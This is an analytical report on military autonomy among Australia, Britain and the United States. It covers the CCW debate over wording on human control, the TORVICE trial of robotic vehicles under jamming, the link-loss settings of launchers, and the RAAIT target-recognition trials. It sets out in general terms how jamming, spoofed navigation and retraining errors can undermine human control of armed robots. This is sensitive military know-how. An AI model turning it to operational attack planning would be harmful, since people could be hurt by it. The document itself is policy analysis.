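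Brazil was worried about the time between choosing a target and attacking it. For example, a commander might select a particular ship and a UUV might find it two days later, next to a ferry. Brazil wanted to exclude the weapon only if its users had determined the circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Britain offered the phrase "circumstances of engagement" and the United States offered "timing of attack". Singapore objected that nobody can determine circumstances in advance, only anticipate them, and proposed that users take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose. The chair's explanation of the final wording does not mention timing.

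### Where the word "human" goes

In 2025 Australia and Britain supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred the word "meaningful".

On 1 September 2026 the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. In this phrase "human" no longer describes the control, which could therefore be a timer or a boundary stored in the weapon's software. Portugal warned that people could read the new wording as allowing control without a human in the loop. The United States welcomed the change. Its delegate argued that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that weapons have had automated controls for decades.

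Britain also supported the change. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate called human mechanisms "only one facet of the broader set of controls" and said it was critical to maintain human judgment. Britain has thus moved from the wording it shared with Australia towards the American wording. A software boundary still works under jamming, but it can only keep a vehicle on the right road, not detect that a bus has broken down there.

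According to the United Nations transcript, Australia said two days later that it was "broadly supportive" of the revised draft and would save its further comments on the human role for an informal session. The statement does not show whether Australia objected to the new word order.

The US delegate also made a more basic objection, that control and human judgment "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". In the American view, they are part of how a country obeys the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Suppose the vehicle on the village road destroys three enemy tanks on its own and harms no civilians, but nobody has any real control over it. If human control were a separate legal standard, the vehicle's users would still have broken the law. In the American view, they would have broken it only if they had violated one of the existing rules, for example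 by failing to take feasible precautions.

The US delegation also opposed allowing indirect control only when a person has specifically determined that the attack would comply with the law. It said that existing law doesn't require this and that a person can't always make such a determination in practice. Türkiye agreed that human control is not a rule of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

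The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was closer to that of the United States than one might expect. It held that existing law already requires people to control a weapon's effects in each particular attack, but it did not ask for direct control over the weapon itself. It disagreed with the United States over whether the measures needed to control those effects are compulsory.

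### Four measures, and whether they are optional

The draft under discussion on 1 September listed four main measures:

- a responsible chain of command assesses the effects of the attack;
- users can limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation;
- the system does not change its own mission parameters without a person's authorisation;
- there is a way to deactivate the system.

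The ICRC wanted all four as a minimum, and noted that none of them sets a number of hours or square kilometres. South Korea and Canada saw them as options that depend on the context. The United States preferred a longer list that each country could choose from, and found it difficult to see why the last two would always be necessary under the rules on attacks.

The Pentagon's own AI principles already call for a way to deactivate systems, but the United States won't accept the same requirement as law. These positions are consistent because a government can revise or waive its own policy, which is also why campaigners don't want to rely on policy.

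The chair had removed a limit on the number of engagements a system may carry out autonomously. Under such a limit, the vehicle on the road could need permission again after attacking its first tank. Portugal, Ireland and the ICRC wanted the limit restored. Türkiye thought it impractical for several machines working together, and Italy feared it would lead armies to buy more machines.

The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is always a military objective, but a farmhouse is one only while troops use it, and they may have left by the time the weapon arrives.

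Ireland made the most consequential proposal, which would require people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". It wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgment indefinitely, since that decision becomes less meaningful as time passes. Singapore answered that this seemed to imply constant human control, which is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That example applies much better to a ship under missile attack than to a vehicle that waits beside a road all morning. The chair's later summary of the adopted report doesn't mention Ireland's requirement.

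### What the adopted report kept

The prohibitions mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon. In the version that the European Union endorsed on 1 September, they cover autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use lawfully. They also cover weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances of their use. This last prohibition comes closest to a rule on human control. Because it depends on the circumstances, it might allow a weapon on an empty mountain road but prohibit the same weapon in a village.

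In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for two more prohibitions, one on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and one on weapons that target people. In September, Human Rights Watch was still asking for a ban on weapons that target people.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with humanitarian law requires human control and judgment, but states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the report. It no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The chair kept a requirement that people can understand how a weapon is used and what effects to expect, which partly overlaps with the deleted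 references.

The Americans also wanted to narrow the law the text refers to. They objected to "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) because it might suggest that human control has a legal basis outside IHL, and proposed referring to the rules "applicable in armed conflict" instead. Britain could accept this wording, and the chair's summary of the adopted report uses the same expression. The chair deleted another paragraph because it contained the word "shall", which some governments considered treaty language. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened existing duties.

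France's list of missing elements includes limits on a system changing its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. The United States also described reviews of modified systems as unfinished, so the Geneva talks also leave open whether Australia must review a retrained target recogniser.

### The 42 states, the General Assembly and the review conference

In September 2025, a year before the report, 42 states jointly told the expert group that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The Cove said they backed "meaningful human control", but the version that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the UN in November does not contain that phrase. It notes growing convergence around "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and says its signatories are ready to negotiate.

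The 42 include France, Germany, Italy and New Zealand, but not Australia, Britain or the United States. Australia and Britain had supported the same phrase about human judgment, so their reluctance was probably more about the call to negotiate than the wording. By August 2026 more than 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

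The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That total does not show how the three AUKUS countries voted. A vote in favour would not have committed them to a treaty, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and an "instrument" need not be binding.

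The CCW's five-yearly review conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the instrument could also combine binding and non-binding parts.

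Two months earlier, the United States had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Britain had asked for a new mandate that built on the report and kept the consensus behind it. Neither called for a binding treaty at that meeting. The result suits both governments fairly well, although supporters of a treaty got a deadline and a commitment to produce a text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open".

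### Is a new treaty necessary?

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon. For example, a commander who sends a weapon into a village without knowing what it will hit may well violate existing rules. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages, and that states should decide for themselves how to control them.

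Ireland replied that the convention exists because general principles need elaboration when new weapons appear. General rules already covered mines and blinding lasers when governments wrote protocols on them. The comparison has limits, because a blinding laser is a recognisable device, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. This makes a treaty harder to write, but it also means a gap in the rules affects more weapons.

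The general rules give the least guidance on how long a person's approval can last. "Feasible precautions" might mean checking the road every ten minutes, or once at dawn. The United States answers that countries have different legal obligations and circumstances, so the necessary measures differ too. This is a good argument against a single time limit for every weapon, but a weaker one against a duty to set *some* limit for each operation, which is roughly what the ICRC asked for.

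Austria wants to avoid a "myriad of national approaches", and the three AUKUS policies fit that description. A treaty would also be harder to change than a directive that the White House can order the Pentagon to rewrite within 90 days. However, a text that needs the agreement of 128 governments may be as vague as the policies it is meant to replace.

States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country would have a veto. But if Russia and the United States stayed out, the treaty would not bind two of the countries whose weapons matter most. Australia and Britain would also have to decide whether to accept limits that their main ally rejects.

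### An armed AUKUS vehicle under the draft's terms

Even if all three countries accepted a binding protocol based on the September text, little would change for the hypothetical vehicle on the village road.

With direct fire, an operator chooses each target, so the rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to the attack. They would not apply to prompted approval either, because an operator who has five seconds to accept a symbol on a map has formally determined a specific target, and the exclusion doesn't depend on how much the operator knew. The protocol would therefore not cover one of the weakest forms of human control, and neither does the American senior review. The text is less clear about a vehicle that can choose its own targets but isn't doing so during the attack. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the rules would cover the vehicle, but the exclusion for specific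 targets suggests that they wouldn't cover the attack.

Supervised fire and advance approval would both fall under the protocol, because "any armoured vehicle on this road" is a class of targets. The commander would have to judge whether the effects could be anticipated and limited, which would be hard to argue with civilian traffic on the road and no communications link. If the army had closed the road, the commander could probably allow the vehicle to attack until noon. The existing limits of one road and one morning would do much to satisfy the draft's measures, and an automatic shutdown at noon might count as a way to deactivate the vehicle.

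Ireland's wording would have made a difference here. A supervisor with a working link could stop the attack when the bus broke down. If the link failed, nobody could act on a new judgment, so the vehicle would have to hold its fire unless governments accepted a pre-set abort rule as a substitute.

A UUV searching a strait for a type of submarine would also count as an autonomous weapon. It would meet the ICRC's proposed restriction more easily than a land vehicle ordered to attack any building that troops are using, because an enemy submarine is military by nature. But a submerged UUV without a communications link would have the same difficulty meeting Ireland's requirement.

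Without the references to design and development, the rules would apply mainly when a force uses a weapon in an armed conflict. A simulated strike at an exercise isn't an attack, so the AUKUS partners could probably continue their trials much as before.

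## Robotic ground vehicles under electronic attack: the TORVICE trial

TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment) was an AUKUS trial of how well robotic vehicles work while an enemy interferes with them. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Savage (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Britain supplied two Vikings, six-wheeled robots that can each carry up to 750 kilograms. The United States supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with self-driving software developed by the US Army, and Australia carried out the interference against the vehicles.

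The organisers set up the vehicles to represent autonomous missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on "long-range precision fires" missions, meaning rocket or missile strikes on distant targets. The vehicles were unarmed. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* cites a US embassy statement for this, and the Australian Department of Defence (2024) and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) confirm it. TORVICE could therefore test the driving, navigation and communications that a robotic launcher needs, but not a launch.

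### Why a remotely driven vehicle needs some autonomy

TORVICE began in 2015 as a joint project of the United States and Australia. In 2016, engineers in Michigan operated a modified Jeep by satellite at Woomera in South Australia. *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016) reports a delay of about one second on the link. Earlier tests had found that even 0.1 to 0.3 seconds makes remote driving much less effective than driving from inside the vehicle. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers about 17 metres in a second. The Jeep's software therefore had to find its own path, and the operators took over only occasionally. The software detected rocks and trees well but had trouble with potholes and ditches.

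The same one-second delay would affect an order to cease fire. That hardly matters for a rocket launcher that takes minutes to prepare, but it could matter a great deal for a machine gun. In 2016 the engineers already hoped that the army's armament centre would help with possibly mounting a weapon on the Jeep in the next phase.

### Three kinds of attack

At Cultana, Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with lasers and electronic warfare (which includes radio jamming). They also disrupted the vehicles' positioning, navigation and timing, which commonly rely on GPS. On an armed vehicle, these attacks would weaken different parts of human control.

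Radio jamming prevents the operator from stopping an engagement. A laser that blinds a camera leaves the operator and the recognition software with less information about the target. False navigation signals can make a vehicle breach limits on where it may attack. Suppose a commander permits attacks only in one valley, and the enemy shifts the vehicle's apparent position by two kilometres. The vehicle could drive into the next valley and open fire while its software still places it inside the boundary. A rocket launcher also uses its own position to calculate the direction and distance to its target, so false signals could spoil its aim.

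Stored limits are an imperfect substitute for a radio link, because an enemy who can jam the radio may well be able to interfere with navigation too.

### What the trial measured and what the governments published

The trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* reports that the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", such as scouting routes, and that the results will make the systems more resilient.

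The announcements do not give the number of missions, the share the vehicles completed or the length of any loss of contact. They also do not compare the vehicles' performance with and without interference. Readers therefore cannot tell from them whether the vehicles did well. The governments have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy could use a list of the attacks that worked to stop the vehicles.

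The two measures, staying connected and completing the mission, could also conflict on an armed vehicle. Staying connected helps people keep control. A high completion rate is clearly good if the mission is to scout a road, but if the mission ends with a rocket strike, that rate could include strikes that nobody was able to stop. A trial of armed vehicles would also need to count how often a vehicle correctly held its fire.

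The official announcements do not state who would have approved a launch or what an armed launcher would have been allowed to do after losing contact. The governments would still have to set these rules after TORVICE, which tested the vehicles' capabilities under attack.

### Settings for link loss

Designers have to decide in advance what a vehicle does when its link fails. They first need to define failure, usually as a certain time without the expected signals. If that time is very short, the vehicle may treat every hill as an enemy attack. If it is long, the vehicle can act for all of it with nobody in contact. After that, there are five main settings:

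- Stop: the vehicle halts where it is and holds its fire.
- Return: it drives to a set place, or to the last place where it had a signal, and holds its fire.
- Keep moving: it continues along its route but may not fire until a person is back in contact and approves.
- Finish an approved engagement: it fires at the target that a person approved before the link failed, and at nothing else.
- Seek new targets: it looks for other targets and attacks them within its stored limits.

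An army could also combine these settings, for example by letting a vehicle keep moving for ten minutes and then return.

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addressed the last setting directly. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that the weapons would not select and engage new targets after communications failed. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement. The practical change may be small, because the department would still class a launcher designed to seek new targets without a link as autonomous, and such a launcher would normally need senior review. But designers now have to work this out from the directive's definitions.

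### A launcher that loses contact after approval

Suppose that at 10:00 an officer approves a strike on an enemy rocket battery parked in a field. The robotic launcher needs five minutes to reach its firing point. At 10:02 the enemy jams the launcher's radio. At 10:04 a drone shows the officer that the battery has left and farm workers have walked into the field. The officer cancels the strike, but the cancellation doesn't reach the launcher. The table applies the five tests of human control to the launcher's use of force at 10:05.

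| Setting | What the launcher does | Knowledge of weapon and target | Limits on area and duration | Time to decide | Power to stop | A responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stands still, holds fire | Met: the officer can look again | Met | Met | Met: it has already stopped | Met |
| Return | Drives back, holds fire | Met: the officer can look again | Met for firing; the route depends on navigation | Met | Met for firing, not for driving | Met |
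| Keep moving | Reaches the firing point, holds fire | Met: the officer can look again | Met for firing; the route depends on navigation | Met | Met for firing, not for driving | Met |
| Finish an approved engagement | Fires at the field | Partly: correct at 10:00, out of date at 10:05 | Partly: one target, but no expiry time | Met, but on old information | Not met | Met if the officer knew it would fire without a link |
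| Seek new targets | Searches for something else to attack | Not met | Met only if it has stored limits and its navigation works | Not met: nobody has considered the new target | Not met | Doubtful: the officer approved only the battery |

The first three settings all save the farm workers, but they also let an enemy stop the launcher from firing with only a jammer. If the battery had stayed in the field and shelled a town, holding fire could have led to deaths too. Stopping is the simplest of the three, but it leaves a truck full of rockets in the open. Keeping it moving is safer for the launcher, as long as the software treats permission to drive and permission to fire separately. If it treats the whole mission as one sequence, the launcher may reach the firing point and fire because that is the next step.

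Letting a jammed launcher finish an approved engagement is the hardest setting to judge. The launcher attacks exactly what a person selected, so it can still count as semi-autonomous under US policy, and the Geneva draft would probably exclude it as well. If the jamming had started just after launch, nobody could have stopped the rocket either, but its flight would soon have ended, whereas a launcher could keep an approval in its memory for hours.

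An expiry time on the approval would solve much of this problem. If the approval had lapsed two minutes after the link failed, the launcher would not have fired at 10:05. The limit could be longer for a bunker in an empty desert, because its surroundings are less likely to change than those of a vehicle in a farmer's field. But somebody has to choose the limit for each target, or at least each type of target, and the officer who approves the strike has to know it.

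Seeking new targets is not very practical for a rocket launcher, because it can't see a field 40 kilometres away. It would need data from a drone or another sensor, and that data would also have to reach it over a link. Seeking them is much more realistic for a vehicle with its own cameras and a gun. If the commander had authorised such a search beforehand, that would be advance approval, with the same weaknesses as on the village road.

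### The US Army's autonomous launcher

The launcher that the vehicles at Cultana represented was already in development. *Army developing new iterations of autonomous missile launcher* (Skelley, 2025) traces it to a project that began in February 2020 with HIMARS, a rocket launcher on a truck. A HIMARS crew receives its mission digitally but drives and fires by hand. According to Aerotech News' *Soldier touchpoints guide successful autonomous launcher demo* (2021), soldiers at Fort Sill in Oklahoma drove a converted HIMARS remotely and fired seven rockets from it. The engineers then built a version without a cab, which fired practice rockets in Arizona in April 2024. Soldiers fired an early version of the launcher again in June 2025.

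A newer prototype, DeepFires, took part in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, an article by an army officer, describes a small crew in a command vehicle directing a robotic launcher and a robotic vehicle that resupplies it with ammunition. The crew can stay kilometres from the launcher. The article states that tactical decisions remain "entirely in the hands of the crew", which suggests the machines handle movement, launching and reloading while people decide what to attack.

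In later phases, one command vehicle is supposed to control up to four launchers. The crew would have to track up to four sets of approvals and notice when a launcher drops off the network. The article mentions several layers of communications to resist jamming, but not what a launcher does if all of them fail.

The army's main programme is now the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML). The U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026) announced a contract worth up to US$33.4 million to combine the launcher's parts over about three years. CAML is still a prototype, and the army has not decided to produce it.

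According to Defense Daily's *Official*, the general in charge wants the medium version to carry both Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and missiles. A single link-loss setting is unlikely to suit both, because a Tomahawk strike on a building can usually wait until the link returns, but a delayed interceptor may be too late to save the people it protects. The software would need to identify which missiles are on board and apply a different rule to each type.

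The US Army also plans a light version with Australia, and wants prototypes to fire live munitions there during the Talisman Sabre exercise in mid-2027. Shephard Media's *US Army seeks CAML-Lite autonomous launcher prototypes for 2027 live-fire trials* lists remote driving, driving between set points and following other vehicles in a convoy among the desired functions. The army also wants the launcher to reload with little human help. None of these functions requires the launcher to choose a target.

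The Vanguard USA's *Army targets CAML-Lite live fire at Talisman Sabre 2027* states, citing a trade report, that no soldiers would operate the systems at the demonstration. The demonstration could therefore show that the launcher works, but it would reveal little about how a military crew makes firing decisions or copes with a lost link.

### Ground robots with the British and Australian armies

Most of the recent British trials used ground robots to find targets for other weapons. *UGVs put to the test*, in the British Army's magazine Soldier, describes an exercise in Kenya in which a Gereon robot located an armoured vehicle and sent the data to a battlegroup headquarters. A loitering munition, a drone that can circle before diving on a target, then hit the vehicle. Defence Industry Europe's *British troops trial first AI-enabled ground-to-air strike chain in Kenya* reports that the sequence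 used only unmanned systems, from detection to damage assessment. However, the data went through the headquarters, where a person presumably approved the strike.

In a later exercise in Kenya, reported in November 2026, two Gereons sent target data directly to ASGARD, the British Army's targeting network, and one also watched a supply route. The manufacturer, ARX Robotics, claimed that the connection made the cycle of finding, deciding and striking ten times faster. Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) notes that the company did not publish its method or the times before and after, or explain what the AI did. The time saved may have come from passing messages faster, which would leave the officer as much time to decide as before, or from shortening the decision itself.

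On Salisbury Plain, a single operator in a crewed vehicle commanded a drone and two ground robots. According to the UK government, their software detected and classified threats and reported them to the operator. Britain has also tried an armed ground robot. A US Army photo caption in Gizmodo's *British Robot Weapons System* says an eight-wheeled British vehicle at Fort Irwin in March 2024 carried an "autonomous weapon system", but does not specify whether the weapon could select targets.

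Australia returned to Cultana in May 2026 for Exercise Black Prince 3, which ended with the detonation of two "sacrificial" ground robots in a simulated attack (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Such a robot is the munition, so deciding to detonate it means deciding to attack. Designers must choose whether a robot that loses contact on the way may still explode or makes itself safe.

Two armed Australian prototypes come from companies rather than the army. *Thales Australia whips together armed UGV in just 6 weeks* (Arthur, 2026) reports that Thales has test-fired its Guardian Angel, a four-wheeled vehicle with a remotely operated weapon mount. BAE Systems Australia has tested how its eight-wheeled ATLAS drives by remote control, travels between set points and avoids obstacles. *Autonomous uncrewed ground vehicle trials completed in Australia by BAE Systems* (Taylor, 2026) reports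 that ATLAS can carry a turret whose software detects, tracks and classifies targets, partly so that one operator can manage several vehicles. The operator could still approve every shot, but could choose only from objects the software had picked out.

These vehicles can also lose contact without enemy interference. When Australia's 1st Armoured Regiment took its robotic vehicles to Townsville in 2025, dense vegetation disrupted communications between them (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). An officer contrasted the humid, hilly training area with the dry plains of Cultana, where TORVICE had taken place. A launcher that stays connected at Cultana may therefore need its link-loss setting much more often in a forest.

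## Shared target-recognition software: the RAAIT trials, 2023 to 2026

Australia, Britain and the United States have also tested whether they can share target-recognition software. Their programme, Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), centres on AI models, which are programs trained on example images to find and label objects such as tanks. The partners exchange these models, run them on each other's drones and retrain them with new images, sometimes during a trial. In an answer on the website Parallel Parliament, a British minister gave the aims as better force protection, surveillance and "precision targeting". The minister also listed a demonstration in South Australia in October 2023, presumably the TORVICE trial of robotic vehicles under attack.

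### Upavon, April 2023

The first trial took place at Upavon airfield in Wiltshire, where delegations from the three governments watched on 28 April 2023. More than 70 military staff, civilians and contractors took part, according to Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023). British Blue Bear Ghost and Australian Insitu CT220 drones searched for and tracked military vehicles. Vehicles at the trial included Viking ground robots, British Challenger 2 tanks and Warrior armoured vehicles, a hired self-propelled gun, and infantry fighting vehicles from the former Eastern Bloc.

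Joint teams built and tested the models, operated the drones, and updated the software to include new kinds of target. Forces News reported that retraining the models was meant to improve performance on known targets and to identify "emergent" ones. The governments claimed to be the first to retrain models in flight and exchange them between nations. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) added that the retraining happened "at the edge", meaning on or near the drones rather than in a distant data centre. It is unclear whether the drones retrained the models themselves or engineers did so on the ground and sent up new versions. The difference matters for human control because engineers on the ground could test a new version before a drone used it.

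The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* describes the mission as surveillance, and nothing suggests that the drones carried weapons. A false detection would therefore have harmed nobody. The governments called the trial a success but did not publish error rates from before or after the retraining.

### Project Convergence, 2024

In 2024 the partners used the software to find targets for simulated strikes (Australian Department of Defence, 2024) at Project Convergence, a US-led exercise. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground".

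GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* gives the fullest account of who did what. A British RedKite drone looked for opposing forces and adjusted to the data it collected. A second drone took high-resolution pictures for confirmation. An add-on to a military map application sent the information to an operations centre, where an "AI officer" verified it and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out a simulated strike. Meanwhile, according to the UK government, an AUKUS team retrained models and loaded them onto the drones.

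The officer had a second drone's pictures, which made this much closer to a real check than approving a symbol on a map in five seconds. But the governments did not publish how long the officer had to decide, how many proposals the officer rejected, or whether anyone could still call off the XT-8 afterwards. They also claimed that AI shortened the time needed to identify targets, but gave no figures.

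### Talisman Sabre, July 2025

At the Talisman Sabre exercise in Australia, the partners ran RAAIT software on air, land and sea vehicles. The vehicles opposed a practice landing at Shoalwater Bay with surveillance and simulated strikes. The Australian Department of Defence does not name the vehicles, describe how the software and the headquarters in charge divided the work, or give any results.

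UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) records a minister's claim that this was the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems", but the British government had already announced a first integration of autonomy and AI at Project Convergence, so it is unclear what was new. A landing is a different problem for recognition software, because a model that has learned to find tanks in fields may do badly with vehicles on a beach, and it may have to tell landing craft from fishing boats.

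The three countries shared software for sound as well as images. At the same exercise, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to analyse data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian department claims that this method located and identified submarines faster than human operators could alone.

### Salisbury Plain, March 2026

The British Army's Warfighting Experiment began with two weeks of preparation. In the third and final week, the three nations took turns flying missions near Copehill Down. Each operator received a search area and a mission type, then launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises. Software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent pictures to the operator's device. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, told the Australian Department of Defence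 (2026) that the AI was "pretty simple". The AI had to find targets in woodland during almost continuous rain.

British, American and Australian servers exchanged the drones' data. The engineers also tried early versions of an "AUKUS AI Toolbox", which is supposed to let the partners quickly train, retrain and share models. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three countries also had to agree on rules for what a swarm may and may not do. The army compared this to giving a soldier orders. It did not publish the rules, which could reveal a lot about human control.

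The accounts describe searches that involved no weapons or strikes. The experiment ended with missions that assessed how well the operators and the technology performed, so scores probably exist, though neither government has released them. The army plans a much larger experiment next year with real and virtual drones. Operators may then have far more pictures to check. Researchers have studied this problem directly in experiments on how people supervise machine advice.

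### "Context-appropriate meaningful human control"

When the UK government announced the results of Project Convergence in August 2024, it said that AUKUS develops and deploys AI in a way that "ensures context-appropriate meaningful human control". The phrase combines "context-appropriate", from the 2022 British policy, which requires only human *involvement*, with "meaningful human control", which campaigners want in a treaty. It does not include the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

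On a strict reading, "meaningful" sets a minimum level of control, and the context determines how much more is necessary. On a looser reading, the context also determines what counts as meaningful, so the assurance requires little more than the British policy does. The government did not explain which it meant.

It is also unclear whether all three governments adopted the wording. The Australian account published on the same day mentions only the values of "safe and responsible use of AI". The partners signed a formal agreement on RAAIT in 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) shows that a member of parliament later asked for its full scope. In reply, the defence minister Luke Pollard listed faster joint development, more dependable systems and better interoperability, but did not mention human control or weapon reviews. The agreement may still cover them, but outsiders can't check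 whether it does.

Project Convergence is the only one of the four trials with a published account of a person approving a particular strike. The AI officer had information about the target and took a positive action, two of the things that the campaign group Article 36 asked for in 2013. The group also wanted people to know how the weapon behaves, which for this officer would have included how often the retrained model was wrong.

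### How a model learns and how testers score it

To train the model, people first mark the objects in thousands of images and label them "tank", "truck" and so on. Over many rounds, the model predicts the labels, and a training program measures the errors and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce them. On Salisbury Plain, soldiers helped to supply the images, a job that a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called "a mammoth task".

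Testers then try the model on images it was not trained on. The model gives each object a confidence score. Its users set a threshold, and the model does not report objects that score below it. Raising the threshold makes the model mark fewer tractors as tanks, but also miss more tanks.

Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the model finds 90 of 100 tanks and wrongly marks 9 of 900 other vehicles as tanks. Of its 99 marks, 91 percent are correct. An army then uses it in a valley with 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles. At the same error rates, it will mark 9 tanks and about 10 civilian vehicles, so more than half its marks will be wrong. A commander who expects 91 percent of them to be correct will be badly misinformed, even though the model is as good as before.

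A model's error rate depends on the camera, the drone's height, the weather and the landscape, so a country can't pass on a single error rate with its model. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, told GPS World that RAAIT allows any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms across the three nations. If each country contributed just one dataset, one model design and one type of drone, there would be 27 combinations to test.

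That extra work is worth accepting because, as Sablon also pointed out, the partners no longer train AI only on US operational data. Images from Australia and Britain should make a model less likely to fail in places where American forces have seldom collected images.

### What retraining can change

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors no longer recognise them. Engineers would then want to retrain the software within hours.

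They could do this by adding pictures of tanks covered in tyres. The new model might find those tanks, but it might also have learned to look for heaps of tyres. Farmers use old tyres to hold down the plastic sheets over silage (fermented animal feed), so the model could start marking farmyards as tanks.

Retraining can also make a model worse at recognising objects it could previously identify, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Engineers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting". They can reduce the risk by mixing old images with the new ones and repeating the old tests. But a partner that has received only the model, without the original images, can't easily do either.

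Operators can also introduce errors. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the models on Salisbury Plain improved through repeated cycles of identification and confirmation. If the confirmations became new training labels, an operator who confirmed a barn as a tank would have trained the model on that mistake. If operators checked only the objects that the model had marked, the tanks it missed would have been missing from the new data.

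### Does a retrained model need another weapon review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of any "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, but does not define "new". Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) argues that an existing weapon becomes new if it changes materially. On this view, changing defensive cyber software so that it attacks enemy networks requires another review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article from the British barristers' group Pump Court Chambers, applies similar reasoning to updates that change how a system selects targets.

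Retraining may or may not be a material change. Teaching a tank recogniser to find boats as well looks like one, but adding fifty pictures of muddy tanks probably isn't, unless the model starts marking muddy tractors as tanks. Only testing the new version can show this, so every change has to be tested even if the rule requires a review only after a material change.

The lawyers also have to decide whether to review software that only proposes targets. Buchan thinks software that informs targeting needs a review, even when people make the final decision, because it directly affects a force's ability to attack and so counts as a "means of warfare". The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. The table draws on Buchan's reading, the national guidance he quotes, and the Lieber Institute's description of US Army rules.

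| Country | Software that only proposes targets | When a change requires another review |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Probably needs a review as a means of warfare | Guidance of 2024 extends reviews of autonomous weapons into their time in service |
| United Kingdom | Probably needs a review as a means of warfare | Guidance of 2016 requires one for any change in a system's use or capability |
| United States | Needs a review only as part of a weapon system | The army requires one if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects |

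The British rule looks the strictest. Retraining is meant to change what a model can do, so the rule, taken literally, would require a review for almost every new version. The Australian guidance partly answers whether legal scrutiny ends once a weapon enters service. But it concerns autonomous weapons, which don't include an unarmed drone that sends a picture to a commander.

### Three countries and one strike

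In a hypothetical case, American engineers train a model to recognise tanks. In their tests, it finds 90 percent of the tanks and wrongly marks 1 percent of other objects as tanks. A British unit loads the model onto an unarmed drone, discovers that the model misses tanks covered in tyres, and retrains it overnight with 300 new pictures. The next morning, the drone marks an object behind a farm as a tank, with a confidence score of 0.9. The British server sends the proposed target to an Australian commander, who approves a rocket strike. The object is a silage heap covered with a sheet and old tyres, and the strike kills two farm workers.

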